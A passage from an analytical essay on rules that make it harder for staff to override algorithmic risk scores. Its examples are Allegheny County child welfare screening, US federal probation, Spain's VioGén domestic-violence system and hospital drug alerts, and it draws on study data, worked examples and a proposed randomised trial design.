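This is encouraging evidence about their judgement, but it is weaker evidence about the approval rule. The rule stayed in place while the fault changed the scores, so the comparison can't show how staff would have behaved without the rule. If the fault pushed a score above the mandatory threshold, closing the referral meant overriding a default in writing, but if it pushed a score down into the middle of the range, a supervisor could investigate with no extra work. If the rule was a serious burden, staff should therefore have corrected scores that were too low more often than scores that were too high. Fear of blame would produce the same pattern, however,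 since a supervisor has more to fear from closing a referral than from opening one.

### Pressure to agree

The county's FAQs include the question "Will caseworkers be afraid to 'defy the score?'" The answer was that supervisors had full discretion to depart from the score, and that in the first full year they had investigated just 63 percent of referrals with a mandatory flag. They had also investigated about 30 percent of referrals with the lowest scores.

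Those figures show that supervisors could disagree and often did, but they don't rule out that some felt pressure. A supervisor might override the flags that were clearly wrong and accept the doubtful ones because she was nervous, and the office would still record hundreds of overrides. The county also sent mixed messages. It used the 63 percent to reassure people that staff were free to disagree, but later in the same document it treated a nearly identical 61 percent as a problem that might need stronger measures.

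Kawakami and colleagues' interviews, published three years later, suggest the worry was justified for some staff. In its summary, the county acknowledges the pressure and the reluctance to do extra work described in the interviews. The county also says screeners felt it discounted their feedback, although it had added a feature for reporting scores that seemed wrong.

The screeners knew little about how the tool worked. Some reran it with slightly different data to see how the score changed, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Their limited knowledge could make an override harder to write up, because "the score seems too high" is a weak explanation from someone who can't say where the score came from. A supervisor who knew that an old case involving a different parent had raised the score could explain her disagreement in one sentence.

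Monitoring may have added to the pressure. The county has described its monthly reports to managers as a way of checking the tool, and told the public that it reviewed overrides. But the screeners who worried about the monthly meetings saw their override counts as a judgement on them. In 2024, the county planned to give staff individual feedback on which kinds of override improved decisions and which made them worse. This could help overconfident supervisors estimate more accurately how often they are right, but it could also make others more reluctant to override, especially if the feedback never covers cases where they wrongly agreed with the tool.

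These interviews can't show how many decisions the pressure changed, because the study was small and people's explanations of their own choices aren't always reliable. Their reluctance to do extra work is still direct evidence that they found the effort a burden, which override rates alone don't provide.

### Racial gaps

Supervisors' overrides also affect how the county treats Black and white families. The tool doesn't use race, but much of its data is related to race. Through the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children scored 15 or higher, compared with 39 percent of white children.

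Cheng and colleagues concluded that workers reduced the racial disparities in the algorithm's decisions, which seems to contradict Rittenhouse and colleagues' conclusion that the algorithm reduced the disparities in workers' decisions. Citing an earlier version of the Rittenhouse study, the county reports that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom staff screened in fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk referrals.

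Both findings can be right because they come from different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with what would have happened if staff had always followed the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made with the tool with those made before it existed. In an invented example, the investigation rate might be 10 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children with staff alone, 15 points higher with the tool alone, and 6 points higher with staff using the tool. The gap would then be smaller than with either staff or the tool alone.

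Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's results suggest that the high-risk default accounts for much of the narrowing. These are the adjusted gaps, with a positive number meaning that staff screened in more Black children than white children:

| Group | Gap before any tool | Gap with the new tool |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | 7.1 points | −0.7 points |
| High score, no protocol | 3.4 points | 4.9 points |
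| Medium score | 3.6 points | 5.5 points |
| Low score, no protocol | 6.9 points | 6.0 points |
| Low-risk protocol | 4.4 points | 0.9 points |

Only the change in the high-risk group is statistically clear. Supervisors who usually follow a default have fewer chances to treat similar families differently. But the same default can also increase the number of Black families investigated, because the tool gives Black children higher scores on average. In the unadjusted data, staff screened in 49 percent of Black children and 42 percent of white children in the earlier period. With the new tool, they screened in 57 and 43 percent, and the gap widened from about 7 to about 13 points. Changes in who was reported and the new policy on open cases probably explain some of this increase.

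Making overrides harder could therefore narrow the gap between Black and white children with the same score while widening the overall gap between the two groups. Which effect matters more depends partly on whether the scores reflect real differences in danger. The evaluators note that nobody knows the true rate of neglect in either group.

### Testing the approval rule by itself

None of these studies varied the approval rule while keeping the tool, the default and the review the same. The Allegheny studies compare periods in which several things changed at once, or examine wrong scores under a single set of rules. Randomised trials at hotlines are possible. The county's summary cites two from Colorado, one that tested a screening tool in Larimer County and another that varied whether staff could see a model's risk information.

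A trial of the rule could show every supervisor the same high-risk notice with "screen in" already selected. Supervisors could change the selection with one click for a randomly chosen third of flagged referrals. For another third, they would also have to write their reasons. For the rest, they would need both written reasons and the approval of a manager who hadn't taken part in the decision. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of having to write reasons, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of needing approval. The county would record who made each override and review the records in the same way across all three groups, to keep the fear of scrutiny as similar as possible.

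A trial should randomize referrals rather than supervisors, because a hotline has few supervisors and they differ. An earlier evaluation in Allegheny could follow only 11 screeners who had handled many referrals both before and after the hotline adopted the tool, so it could have detected only a very large change in their consistency.

Detecting a fall in the override rate from 25 to 20 percent would take about 1,100 referrals per group. Allegheny received 11,751 discretionary referrals in 2017. In the later evaluation, roughly a quarter of children qualified for the high-risk protocol. If the same share of referrals qualified, the county would have nearly 3,000 a year and the trial would take a little over a year.

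An independent panel could assess whether the rule improved decisions by reading a random sample of accepted and overridden referrals from each group and judging whether an investigation was justified in each case. The panel would not see the score or the decision.

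## Rules that burden overrides in one direction only

Allegheny's supervisors apparently have to explain in writing why they closed a high-risk referral, but not why they investigated a low-risk one. This is a *directional burden*, meaning that overriding takes more work in one direction than the other. In the strictest version, reviewers may raise a person's risk level freely but may not lower it. A directional burden can also favour leniency, as in Kentucky, where judges had to give a reason for requiring money bail from a low-risk defendant but not for releasing a high-risk one.

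Requiring extra work for every override keeps more cases at the level the software gave them. If the requirement applies only to lowering a level, it also leaves more people at higher levels, because reviewers keep moving some cases up but move fewer down.

### A caseload of 1,000

Suppose software rates 200 of 1,000 people as high risk and the other 800 as low risk. Reviewers want to raise 60 of the low ratings and lower 60 of the high ones. They are right about 40 people in each group and wrong about 20, so their errors are balanced. If both changes are easy, reviewers make all 120, and the number of people rated high risk stays at 200.

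Now suppose that lowering a rating requires a manager's approval. Reviewers ask for it only in the 20 cases where they are surest, and they are right in 18 of those. Except for the total rated high, the table's figures cover only the 120 people whose ratings the reviewers disagreed with.

| Rule for lowering | Raised | Lowered | Total rated high | Needlessly rated high | Wrongly rated low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
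| No extra work | 60 | 60 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Manager's approval | 60 | 20 | 240 | 42 | 2 |
| Not allowed | 60 | 0 | 260 | 60 | 0 |

The share of people rated high rises from 20 percent to 24 percent with the approval rule and to 26 percent with the ban, even though the reviewers were no more inclined to raise ratings than to lower them.

The approval rule prevents 18 wrong low ratings and adds 22 needless high ones. Ignoring the time that approvals take, the rule is worth having if missing a danger is more than about 1.2 times as bad as intervening needlessly. Replacing it with a ban prevents only 2 more wrong low ratings and adds 18 more needless high ones, so the ban is worth the change only if missing a danger is more than nine times as bad. The ban does so much worse because it stops reviewers from lowering ratings even when they are surest that they should.

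### Child protection forms

Structured Decision Making is a set of scored checklists that child protection agencies use to rate families. A family risk form from North Carolina's health and human services department (NCDHHS) works the same way. A total of 0 to 2 points means low risk, 3 to 5 means moderate risk and 6 to 13 means high risk. The worker can then apply one of two kinds of override.

A policy override moves a family straight to high risk for one of a few listed reasons, such as a non-accidental injury to an infant or the death of a sibling from abuse or neglect. The worker marks the reason on the form. A discretionary override moves the family up or down one level and requires a supervisor's approval and a written reason.

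Discretionary overrides take the same formal work whether they raise or lower the risk level, but policy overrides can only raise it. A family with no points can move to high risk for a listed reason, while a family with six points can drop no lower than moderate, and only with approval.

### Federal probation

US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to decide how closely to supervise people after a conviction. It has 15 items and four risk levels: low, low/moderate, moderate and high. Officers may raise or lower the level, but a supervisor must approve every change. Policy overrides cover people who have been convicted of a sex offence, are persistently violent, have a severe mental illness, or are young and have a long criminal record. The officer must write a full justification for any other override.

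Although the approval rule is the same in both directions, nearly all the overrides raised the risk rating. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016), looked at 58,524 people and found that officers had overridden 9.4 percent of the ratings, with only 2 percent of those overrides downward. Officers lowered the ratings of six of the 3,356 people whom the tool rated as high risk. Overrides doubled the share of people at the high level, from 5.7 to 11.4 percent.

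*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) found much the same among 259,571 people, covering the earlier period and several more years. Officers overrode 10.6 percent of the ratings, and about 99 percent of those overrides were upward. The published counts imply that overrides raised the share of people at the high level from 8.5 to about 15 percent.

Part of the explanation is a policy on sex offences, which accounted for 45 percent of the overrides in the larger study. It recommended that officers start these people at the high level while investigating, then lower those who turned out to be less dangerous. But about 98 percent of the discretionary overrides were upward too. Officers may have been cautious or afraid of blame, or supervisors may have approved increases more readily than decreases. The studies don't report how many requests supervisors refused.

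If officers were seeing dangers that the score had missed, the people they raised should have had more arrests than others with the same original level. The 2016 study compared arrest rates over twelve months:

| Original level | Arrest rate, level unchanged | Arrest rate, raised to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | not applicable |

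The people whom officers raised had almost exactly the arrest rates that their original levels predicted. Arrests for violent offences showed a similar pattern.

The larger study measured accuracy with the AUC, roughly the chance that a person with a new arrest had a higher rating than a person without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among people with overrides, the AUC over two years was 0.67 for the original levels and 0.56 for the changed levels. For the sex offence overrides it fell to 0.51, because nearly everyone ended up at the same level. For discretionary overrides it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the drop came from a blanket policy rather than officers' judgements about individuals.

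Closer supervision might have prevented some arrests and made good overrides look bad. Officers had 3.1 contacts a month with low-risk people they had raised to high, compared with 1.1 for other low-risk people. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall arrest rate of the overridden group was 15 percent under both sets of levels. But both calculations use the same people and arrests, so the rate couldn't have differed. The table gives a better reason to doubt the explanation. If everyone raised to high had been as dangerous as the people the tool rated high, supervision would have had to cut the arrest rate from 32 percent to 4 percent in one group and to 21 percent in another, bringing each group back to its original rate.

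The few people whose risk level officers lowered did fairly well. Officers moved 62 people from low/moderate to low, and about four of them (6.5 percent) were arrested, a rate between the usual rates for the two levels. Officers may have had useful knowledge about people who were safer than their scores suggested, but they lowered too few people's levels for anyone to tell. If officers had done this more often, they would also have lowered the level in more doubtful cases.

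Overrides can make predictions worse even when most of them lower the risk level. Cohen and colleagues describe a Canadian study by Guay and Parent in which staff lowered the risk levels of 144 people and raised those of 93, and the changed levels predicted reoffending less well than the originals.

### What Spanish police may change

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will do so again. An officer fills in a form and the software calculates a risk level, which determines how the police protect the woman. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) describes measures ranging from occasional discreet checks to guarding her house.

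The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de Procedimiento 2020* (2020), an Interior Ministry manual, allowed officers to correct the automatic result upward if they had information that justified it. The software also had an upward-only step, a second calculation called the H scale. It checked women rated at the three lowest levels for signs that the man might kill, and raised some to a higher level.

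Officers rarely used their power to raise the level. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that they kept the automatic rating in 95 percent of cases, and officials gave the New York Times about the same figure in 2024. AlgorithmWatch traces the figure to a 2014 study, so the later reports may be repeating an old number. If the figure is right, an upward-only rule could have raised the share of women at the higher levels by at most five percentage points.

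Officers lowered a rating in at least one case before the 2020 manual. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who reported her husband and asked the Civil Guard for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low, and the officers, without making further inquiries, changed this to "no apreciado", meaning they saw no particular risk. In September 2020 a Spanish court held the Interior Ministry responsible for protecting her inadequately.

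The rules changed on June 30, 2025, when the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) took effect. Under it, officers make the final decision and may "modify" the result when they have information that justifies it. The wording doesn't specify a direction. The ministry also abolished the "no apreciado" level, partly because some women with that rating had later been assaulted. Low is now the lowest level, so officers can no longer make the change that led to the court case. The ministry's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025), with figures to the end of October 2025, treats this protocol as the one in force.

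### The safety argument

People who defend directional burdens usually argue that it is better to be too careful than to miss a danger. Many federal officers took this view of people with sex offence convictions, according to Cohen and colleagues. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Missing a danger does more harm than intervening needlessly.
2. Reviewers sometimes lower a risk level when they shouldn't.
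3. The burden prevents enough of these mistakes to make up for the correct lowerings it also prevents.
4. The agency can handle the additional high-risk cases without neglecting other people.

Domestic violence is a strong case for the premise about harm, since a missed danger can mean a woman's death. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, found that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. But a ban on lowering ratings could have helped only women whose rating an officer had lowered. If the software's own rating was too low, an officer had to notice and raise it.

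The Spanish court case shows that officers sometimes lower a rating wrongly. They may also have a selfish reason to lower one, because a lower level usually means less work. But federal officers lowered almost none of the high ratings. Where officers so rarely lower ratings, a new burden on lowering them would prevent few mistakes.

Whether the burden prevents enough mistakes depends on which lowerings it stops, as the invented caseload showed.

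When capacity is limited, raising one person's risk level can leave fewer resources for others. In the 2016 probation study, officers raised about 1,270 low-risk people to the high level. At two additional contacts a month each, this required about 2,500 contacts a month that officers could have spent on people with a much higher chance of arrest. Money may limit protection in Spain too. Eticas Foundation claims that VioGén gives only as many "extreme" ratings as the system can afford. If so, raising one woman's level might leave less protection for another.

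### Counting the same preference twice

Even if all four premises are true, the agency may already have accounted for the greater harm of a missed danger when it chose the cutoff score for high risk. Making overrides harder in only one direction would then count that harm twice.

Suppose officials decide that missing a danger is nine times as bad as intervening needlessly. They should then rate a person as high risk whenever the chance of harm is above 10 percent. In doing so, they accept that nine in ten people right at this cut-off would have been fine without intervention.

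A reviewer then learns something that brings one person's risk down to 7 percent. By the officials' standard she should lower the rating, but that requires approval, and getting it feels half as bad to her as a needless intervention. So she lowers a rating only when the risk is below 5 percent. That is the right cut-off for someone who thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a needless intervention, but the officials consider it nine times as bad.

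For 200 people whose risks are spread evenly between 5 and 10 percent, keeping the high rating catches 15 dangers and causes 185 needless interventions. The agency treats catching one danger as worth nine needless interventions, so 15 catches justify only 135. By the agency's own standard, keeping the high rating does more harm than good, even before counting the time spent on approvals.

Orange County, California, treats the caution built into its custody intake tool as a reason not to add more. According to OC Probation's *Custody Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (2022), the tool is "weighted toward maximizing public safety", and officers should generally trust its result partly for that reason. An administrator who wants to override it and approve a booking into custody must first consult the intake supervisor.

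The objection doesn't apply to every rule that burdens overrides in only one direction. An agency may have set its cut-off to match its staffing, without considering which mistake is worse. The score may also predict the wrong harm. VioGén's original calculation estimated the risk of another assault, and a cut-off chosen for assaults may be too high for killings. The H scale was meant to correct this. Whether the upward-only rule for officers then counted the danger of homicide a second time depends on how the ministry chose the cut-offs for both calculations.

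Requiring extra work to lower a risk score can also help if reviewers tend to underestimate risk, just as an override form can offset overconfidence. An agency would need evidence that its reviewers make this error before relying on the rule to correct it.

The federal evidence points to the opposite error. Cohen and colleagues found that over half of the reasons officers gave for discretionary overrides involved things the tool had already scored, such as drug problems or criminal history. This counts facts twice, rather than preferences, but it also pushes ratings up, and a rule that makes it harder to lower ratings would not prevent that.

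An agency that wants more caution could lower the cut-off for a high rating instead. More people would start with a high rating, including some whom no reviewer would have thought to raise. A reviewer who learned that a violent husband had moved abroad could still lower the rating without asking permission.

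## Forced responses, hard stops and outside approval in clinical ordering

At a hotline or in a probation office, overriding a recommendation usually takes at least as much work as accepting it. In a hospital, overriding often takes less work, because a doctor can dismiss a warning with a click but must change the order to heed it. Hospitals have tried several ways of making dismissal harder, and researchers have tested some of them in randomised trials on working clinicians, so medicine has better evidence on this question than child welfare or the courts.

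### What each design requires

Suppose a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The combination raises the risk of bleeding. To heed the warning, she cancels the ibuprofen, picks another painkiller, checks that it suits the patient, works out the dose and signs the new order. Those five steps might take two minutes, whichever kind of alert the hospital uses. The work of overriding depends on the design:

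| Design | Steps to override | Time to override | Net burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | None | 0 seconds | −120 seconds |
| Dismissible pop-up | Click | 2 seconds | −118 seconds |
| Required reason | Pick a reason, click | 7 seconds | −113 seconds |
| Reason visible in the patient's record | Think of a reason, type it, click | 30 seconds | −90 seconds |
| Hard stop with outside approval | Call a pharmacist, wait, explain, enter the order again | 10 minutes | +480 seconds |

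The times for the pop-up and the required reason are close to what researchers have measured for other alerts, and the other times are invented. Overriding takes more work than heeding only in the bottom row. Adding a required reason to a pop-up more than triples the time an override takes, but the doctor still saves nearly two minutes by overriding.

In the threshold model, such a change should matter little. If either mistake is as bad as 100 minutes of work and the doctor feels a fifth of the consequences, her threshold for overriding is about 0.45 with either a pop-up or a required reason, and 0.70 with outside approval. Many warnings concern much smaller risks. If either mistake is only as bad as ten minutes of work, her threshold is 0.01 with a pop-up and 0.03 with a required reason, so she overrides even a warning she thinks is 95 percent likely to be right, but she never overrides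 one that requires outside approval.

Hospitals and researchers don't use the names of these designs consistently. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, use "hard stop" strictly, for a block that only a third party can lift or that no one can. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a study based on interviews with administrators and prescribers, applies the term to any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System*, use a similarly loose definition, which would include a seven-second menu. In their review of 106 randomised trials, they count hard stops in 19 of the 80 trials with interruptive alerts.

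### Why clinicians override most alerts

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3 percent of the warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, even though the hospital's software required a reason for overriding its middle tier of alerts.

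About 60 percent of the overrides were appropriate. If that share held for these three kinds of warning, every 100 warnings led to about 44 appropriate overrides and 29 inappropriate ones. Among overridden alerts, the override was appropriate for 98 percent of duplicate drug alerts and 96.5 percent of allergy alerts, but for only 2.2 percent of alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function.

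Effort alone can't explain those figures. Clinicians dismissed duplicate drug warnings mostly because the warnings were wrong, and a longer form would have wasted their time or pushed them into accepting bad advice. Requiring extra work to override makes more sense for the kidney alerts, since almost every override it prevented would have been a mistake.

A later study, *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020), found even more overrides. Clinicians overrode nearly 96 percent of over 16,000 drug interaction alerts from a newly installed ordering system, and 45.4 percent of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode 87 percent of the high-priority alerts, and only 0.5 percent of those overrides were appropriate.

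The most severe of these high-priority interactions had previously triggered hard stops. Once clinicians could dismiss the warnings, many placed orders that reviewers considered inappropriate. The study has no override rate from the earlier period, so it can't show how much the design change contributed to these orders.

Edrees and colleagues counted 5.1 adverse drug events (injuries from medication) per 100 overrides, so a clinician who dismisses a serious warning will usually see nothing go wrong. If she judges warnings by what happens to her own patients, she may conclude that a warning is unimportant when she has been lucky.

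These figures describe alerts from about a decade ago, but high rates are common elsewhere. In 34 published studies from Asia, Europe and the United States, override rates for drug interaction alerts ranged from 55 to 98 percent. However, doctors using a system called MedGuard for outpatient prescriptions overrode only 39 percent of alerts (545 of 1,409). MedGuard produced an alert for fewer than 3 percent of prescriptions, which may have made doctors take each one more seriously.

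Override rates also depend on what researchers count. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts and found two main methods. Some researchers counted clicks on a button that changed or cancelled the order. Others searched the patient's chart for any change that followed the advice. Three articles used both methods on the same alerts:

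| Study | Acceptance by clicks | Acceptance by chart changes |
|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues | 26% | 41% |
| Slight and colleagues | 40% | 66% |
| McCoy and colleagues | 18% | 47% |

In McCoy's study, the override rate was therefore 82 percent by one method and 53 percent by the other. A doctor who closes a warning about warfarin and lowers the dose an hour later has followed the advice, but the system records an override. We would expect this when following a warning takes longer than overriding it, because the doctor closes the pop-up, finishes what she was doing and corrects the order when she has time. If a hospital made the pop-up harder to close, doctors might then correct the order sooner without changing what the patient receives.

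### Requiring a reason

Brian Strom, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, led two trials that tested different ways of making overrides harder. Both trials involved warfarin and assigned clinicians at random.

In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts, which appeared when someone ordered warfarin together with a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug, the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. One group saw the hospital's commercial alert, a passive message box. The other saw a customised alert that requested a "reason for override", according to the trial's registry entry as republished by Veeva.

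The trial ran from August 2006 to December 2007. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician didn't reorder the drug that had triggered the alert. Clinicians responded this way to 114 of 464 customised alerts, or 25 percent, and to 154 of 560 passive alerts, or 28 percent. If anything, requiring a reason made desirable responses slightly less common.

Strom and colleagues concluded that the requirement had no effect beyond that of the passive alert, which is a little stronger than their data allow. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert as with the passive one (95 percent confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The requirement could therefore have had any effect from cutting those odds by nearly a third to more than doubling them. A large improvement is unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

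The result fits the threshold model. The requirement added a few seconds to an override, while heeding the alert still meant finding another painkiller. Clinicians may also have had good reasons for the combination, such as a short course of painkillers with close monitoring, and a form wouldn't have given them a reason to change their minds.

Hussain and colleagues' review supports the same conclusion. Besides the ordinary pop-up, the most common designs ranked alerts by risk, offered shortcuts for correcting the order, required a reason for overriding, or sent different alerts to pharmacists and prescribers. Of these, only sending different alerts to the two groups appeared to raise acceptance by prescribers.

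The review compared different alerts at different hospitals, so it is weaker evidence than the trial. A hospital might require reasons mainly for warnings that its clinicians are already ignoring, which would hide any benefit. The reviewers also left out hard stops because they wanted to know how prescribers behaved when free to choose.

Effort alone doesn't easily explain the finding about shortcuts. A button that lowers a dose from 50 to 25 milligrams makes following the advice nearly as quick as overriding it, so it should have raised acceptance. Clinicians may have mostly disagreed with the advice, or the button may have offered a correction they didn't want. A randomised trial that changed only the button would be a better test.

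### A nearly hard stop

Strom's other trial tested a much greater burden, with warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic also known as Bactrim or Septra. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Strom called the pair "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

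The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals in Philadelphia to one of two groups. In one, a "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. No one else had to agree, so almost the only obstacle was the extra effort. The other group kept the usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened when a clinician ordered both drugs.

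| | Warfarin and a painkiller | Warfarin and the antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Burden tested | Required reason | Inconvenient certification |
| Comparison | Passive message | Pharmacist's intervention |
| Desired responses with the burden | 114 of 464 (25%) | 111 of 194 (57%) |
| Desired responses without it | 154 of 560 (28%) | 20 of 148 (14%) |

The nearly hard stop roughly quadrupled the share of desired responses. Here too, a response counted as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug, in this case within ten minutes of the alert. That short window may have made the nearly hard stop look more effective than it was. If a pharmacist had phoned after 15 minutes and persuaded the doctor to change the order, the trial would not have counted the change.

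The trial began in August 2006 and ended early, in February 2007. According to Penn Medicine, the university's research ethics review board stopped it because four patients in the nearly hard stop group had received necessary treatment late, two the antibiotic and two warfarin. None came to harm, but International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days.

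The board had originally rejected the study for the opposite reason. It thought the new alert was so obviously effective that giving other clinicians the usual pharmacist intervention would be unethical.

Some patients need both drugs. About 300 patients a year received the pair at the university's hospitals, and Strom gave patients with HIV as an example of those for whom the combination could be right. When a doctor gives up on an order for a patient who needs both drugs because the certification is too inconvenient, she makes a missed error, since the recommendation was wrong for that patient. The trial's main measure would still count her response as desirable.

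Delays can also happen when a clinician follows the alert incorrectly. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) quotes the trial's description of the harm, which includes "inadvertent warfarin discontinuation". A doctor who meant to avoid the antibiotic might have stopped the warfarin by mistake.

Four patients are too few to give a reliable rate, but they allow a rough comparison. If clinicians with the nearly hard stop had responded like the other group, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. The nearly hard stop therefore prevented about 85 additional orders and delayed treatment for four people, or about one delay for every 21 orders prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 orders would have led to bleeding. If one in ten would have, the nearly hard stop prevented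 eight or nine bleeds, but at one in a hundred it probably prevented one at most.

The hospital could have kept much of the benefit by making the certification easy for patients with a known need for both drugs. For example, doctors treating someone with HIV could have had a one-click exemption, while everyone else faced the inconvenient method. The risk is that doctors would learn to click the exemption just to get an order through.

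### Reasons that colleagues can read

A doctor who writes a reason in the patient's record spends half a minute typing, and her colleagues may read what she wrote. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested requiring doctors to write such a reason when prescribing antibiotics for coughs, colds and other acute respiratory infections. Roughly half of the antibiotics that American doctors prescribe for these infections are for diagnoses where antibiotics do no good, according to Medical Xpress' *Effectiveness of behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016).

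The trial had three interventions. When a clinician was prescribing an unsuitable antibiotic, "accountable justification" prompted her to type her reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If she left the box empty, a note that she had given no justification appeared instead. "Peer comparison" sent clinicians emails that compared their prescribing with that of the best performers. "Suggested alternatives" showed them other treatments they could order.

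| Intervention | Extra work to prescribe the antibiotic | Social pressure | Significant reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable justification | Typing a reason | Colleagues can read it | Yes |
| Peer comparison | None | Clinician learns how she compares | Yes |
| Suggested alternatives | Getting past a list of treatments | None | No |

Peer comparison shows that social pressure can change prescribing without extra work. It doesn't show how much of the effect of accountable justification came from visibility, because that intervention also required typing. A clinician could avoid almost all of that work by leaving the box empty, but then anyone who opened the record would see that she hadn't justified the prescription. This suggests that the visible note, more than the typing, deterred clinicians who were tempted to skip the box.

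To separate the effect of typing a reason from the effect of others seeing it, researchers would need a group who typed reasons that nobody else could read. Strom's study comes close if, as seems likely, colleagues rarely looked at the reasons clinicians had to enter. That requirement had no measurable effect, whereas Meeker and colleagues reduced inappropriate prescribing by requiring reasons that others could see. This suggests that visibility mattered more than typing.

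The two trials also differ in other ways. A doctor who gives up an antibiotic for a cold doesn't need to find a replacement, so heeding the prompt takes little work in the software. She may have to spend several minutes explaining to a disappointed patient why he isn't getting a prescription, but a different form is unlikely to shorten that conversation. She may also already agree that the antibiotic is useless. A doctor who heeds a prompt when treating a painful joint in someone on warfarin still has to find another way to treat the pain.

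The visible note exposes doctors to blame, since it shows who prescribed the antibiotic and why. But a weak reason may also embarrass a doctor even if the patient does well. As with changes to sales forecasts, having to give a reason may therefore discourage poorly supported decisions more than well supported ones.

The benefit faded after the interventions ended. When they ended, the rate of inappropriate prescribing was 6.1 percent in the practices that had used accountable justification and 14.2 percent in the control practices. Later, the rates were 10.2 and 11.8 percent. The improvement seems to have depended on the prompt, since it should have lasted longer if writing reasons had taught doctors to prescribe better. Either the effort of writing a reason or its visibility to others could explain the prompt's effect.

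A small pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, had tested the same interventions as the trial on three or four clinicians per group. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 8.0 percentage points among clinicians who had to justify antibiotics and by 8.6 points in the control group, which received no intervention. A hospital that introduced a reason requirement and only compared prescribing before and afterwards could have credited the requirement with an improvement that was happening anyway.

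### Workarounds

Powers and colleagues' review covers 32 articles on hard stops. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, an article about the review, reports that four of the studies compared a hard stop with a soft stop, which lets a clinician proceed after entering a reason. The hard stop worked better in three of them. In one, it saved significantly more money by preventing unnecessary duplicate laboratory tests. The fourth tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients and found no difference. None of the four compared how often patients came to harm.

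The overall success rate is less clear. TechTarget first reports that outcomes improved in 88 percent of the articles, but later says that only half of the studies of patients' health had positive results. The direct comparisons better show the effect of the additional burden, because when a hard stop does better than no alert, the warning alone might explain the improvement.

Ten studies looked at what users thought of hard stops, and three of those found poor acceptance. The problems they describe would make a hard stop look more successful than it was:

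- One hospital made clinicians record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. Documentation didn't increase, and users said they avoided the template because of the hard stop.
- In another study, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold that would trigger the alert.
- A third hospital required doctors to complete a pain assessment. Many took the fastest route through it, even when this produced inaccurate or contradictory records.

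Making an alert harder to override can damage the information that later recommendations depend on. Suppose an alert blocks doses of a drug above a weight-based limit, and a doctor enters a higher weight to get past it. The patient receives the dose that the hospital meant to block, and no alert fires, so the override rate improves. The false weight stays in the record, where the next doctor may use it to calculate the dose of another drug.

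Studies that reported better acceptance mostly attributed it to careful introduction, in which staff helped with the design and hospitals responded quickly to their complaints. One study attributed the acceptability of its hard stop to how rarely it appeared.

### Seconds per alert and minutes per shift

Having to give a reason for an override takes up very little of a doctor's day. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) measured how long 1.2 million pop-up alerts stayed open at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. The study left out drug interaction alerts, which the researchers couldn't time accurately, so its figures cover other safety warnings, reminders and requests for missing information.

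In hospital wards, a pop-up that a clinician could close with one click stayed open for a median of 2.2 to 2.3 seconds, while one that required choosing from a menu or typing a reply took 7.1 seconds. In outpatient clinics, the times were about 3.5 and 6.0 seconds. The typical clinician saw 12 pop-ups a month, and even the busiest 5 percent, who averaged 169, spent only 13 minutes a month on them.

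Alerts are more frequent when doctors enter many orders. TechTarget quotes an estimate that 6 to 8 percent of orders produce an alert. If a doctor enters 100 orders in a shift and gets seven alerts, the cost of dealing with all of them in the same way would be:

| Response | Time per alert | Time per shift |
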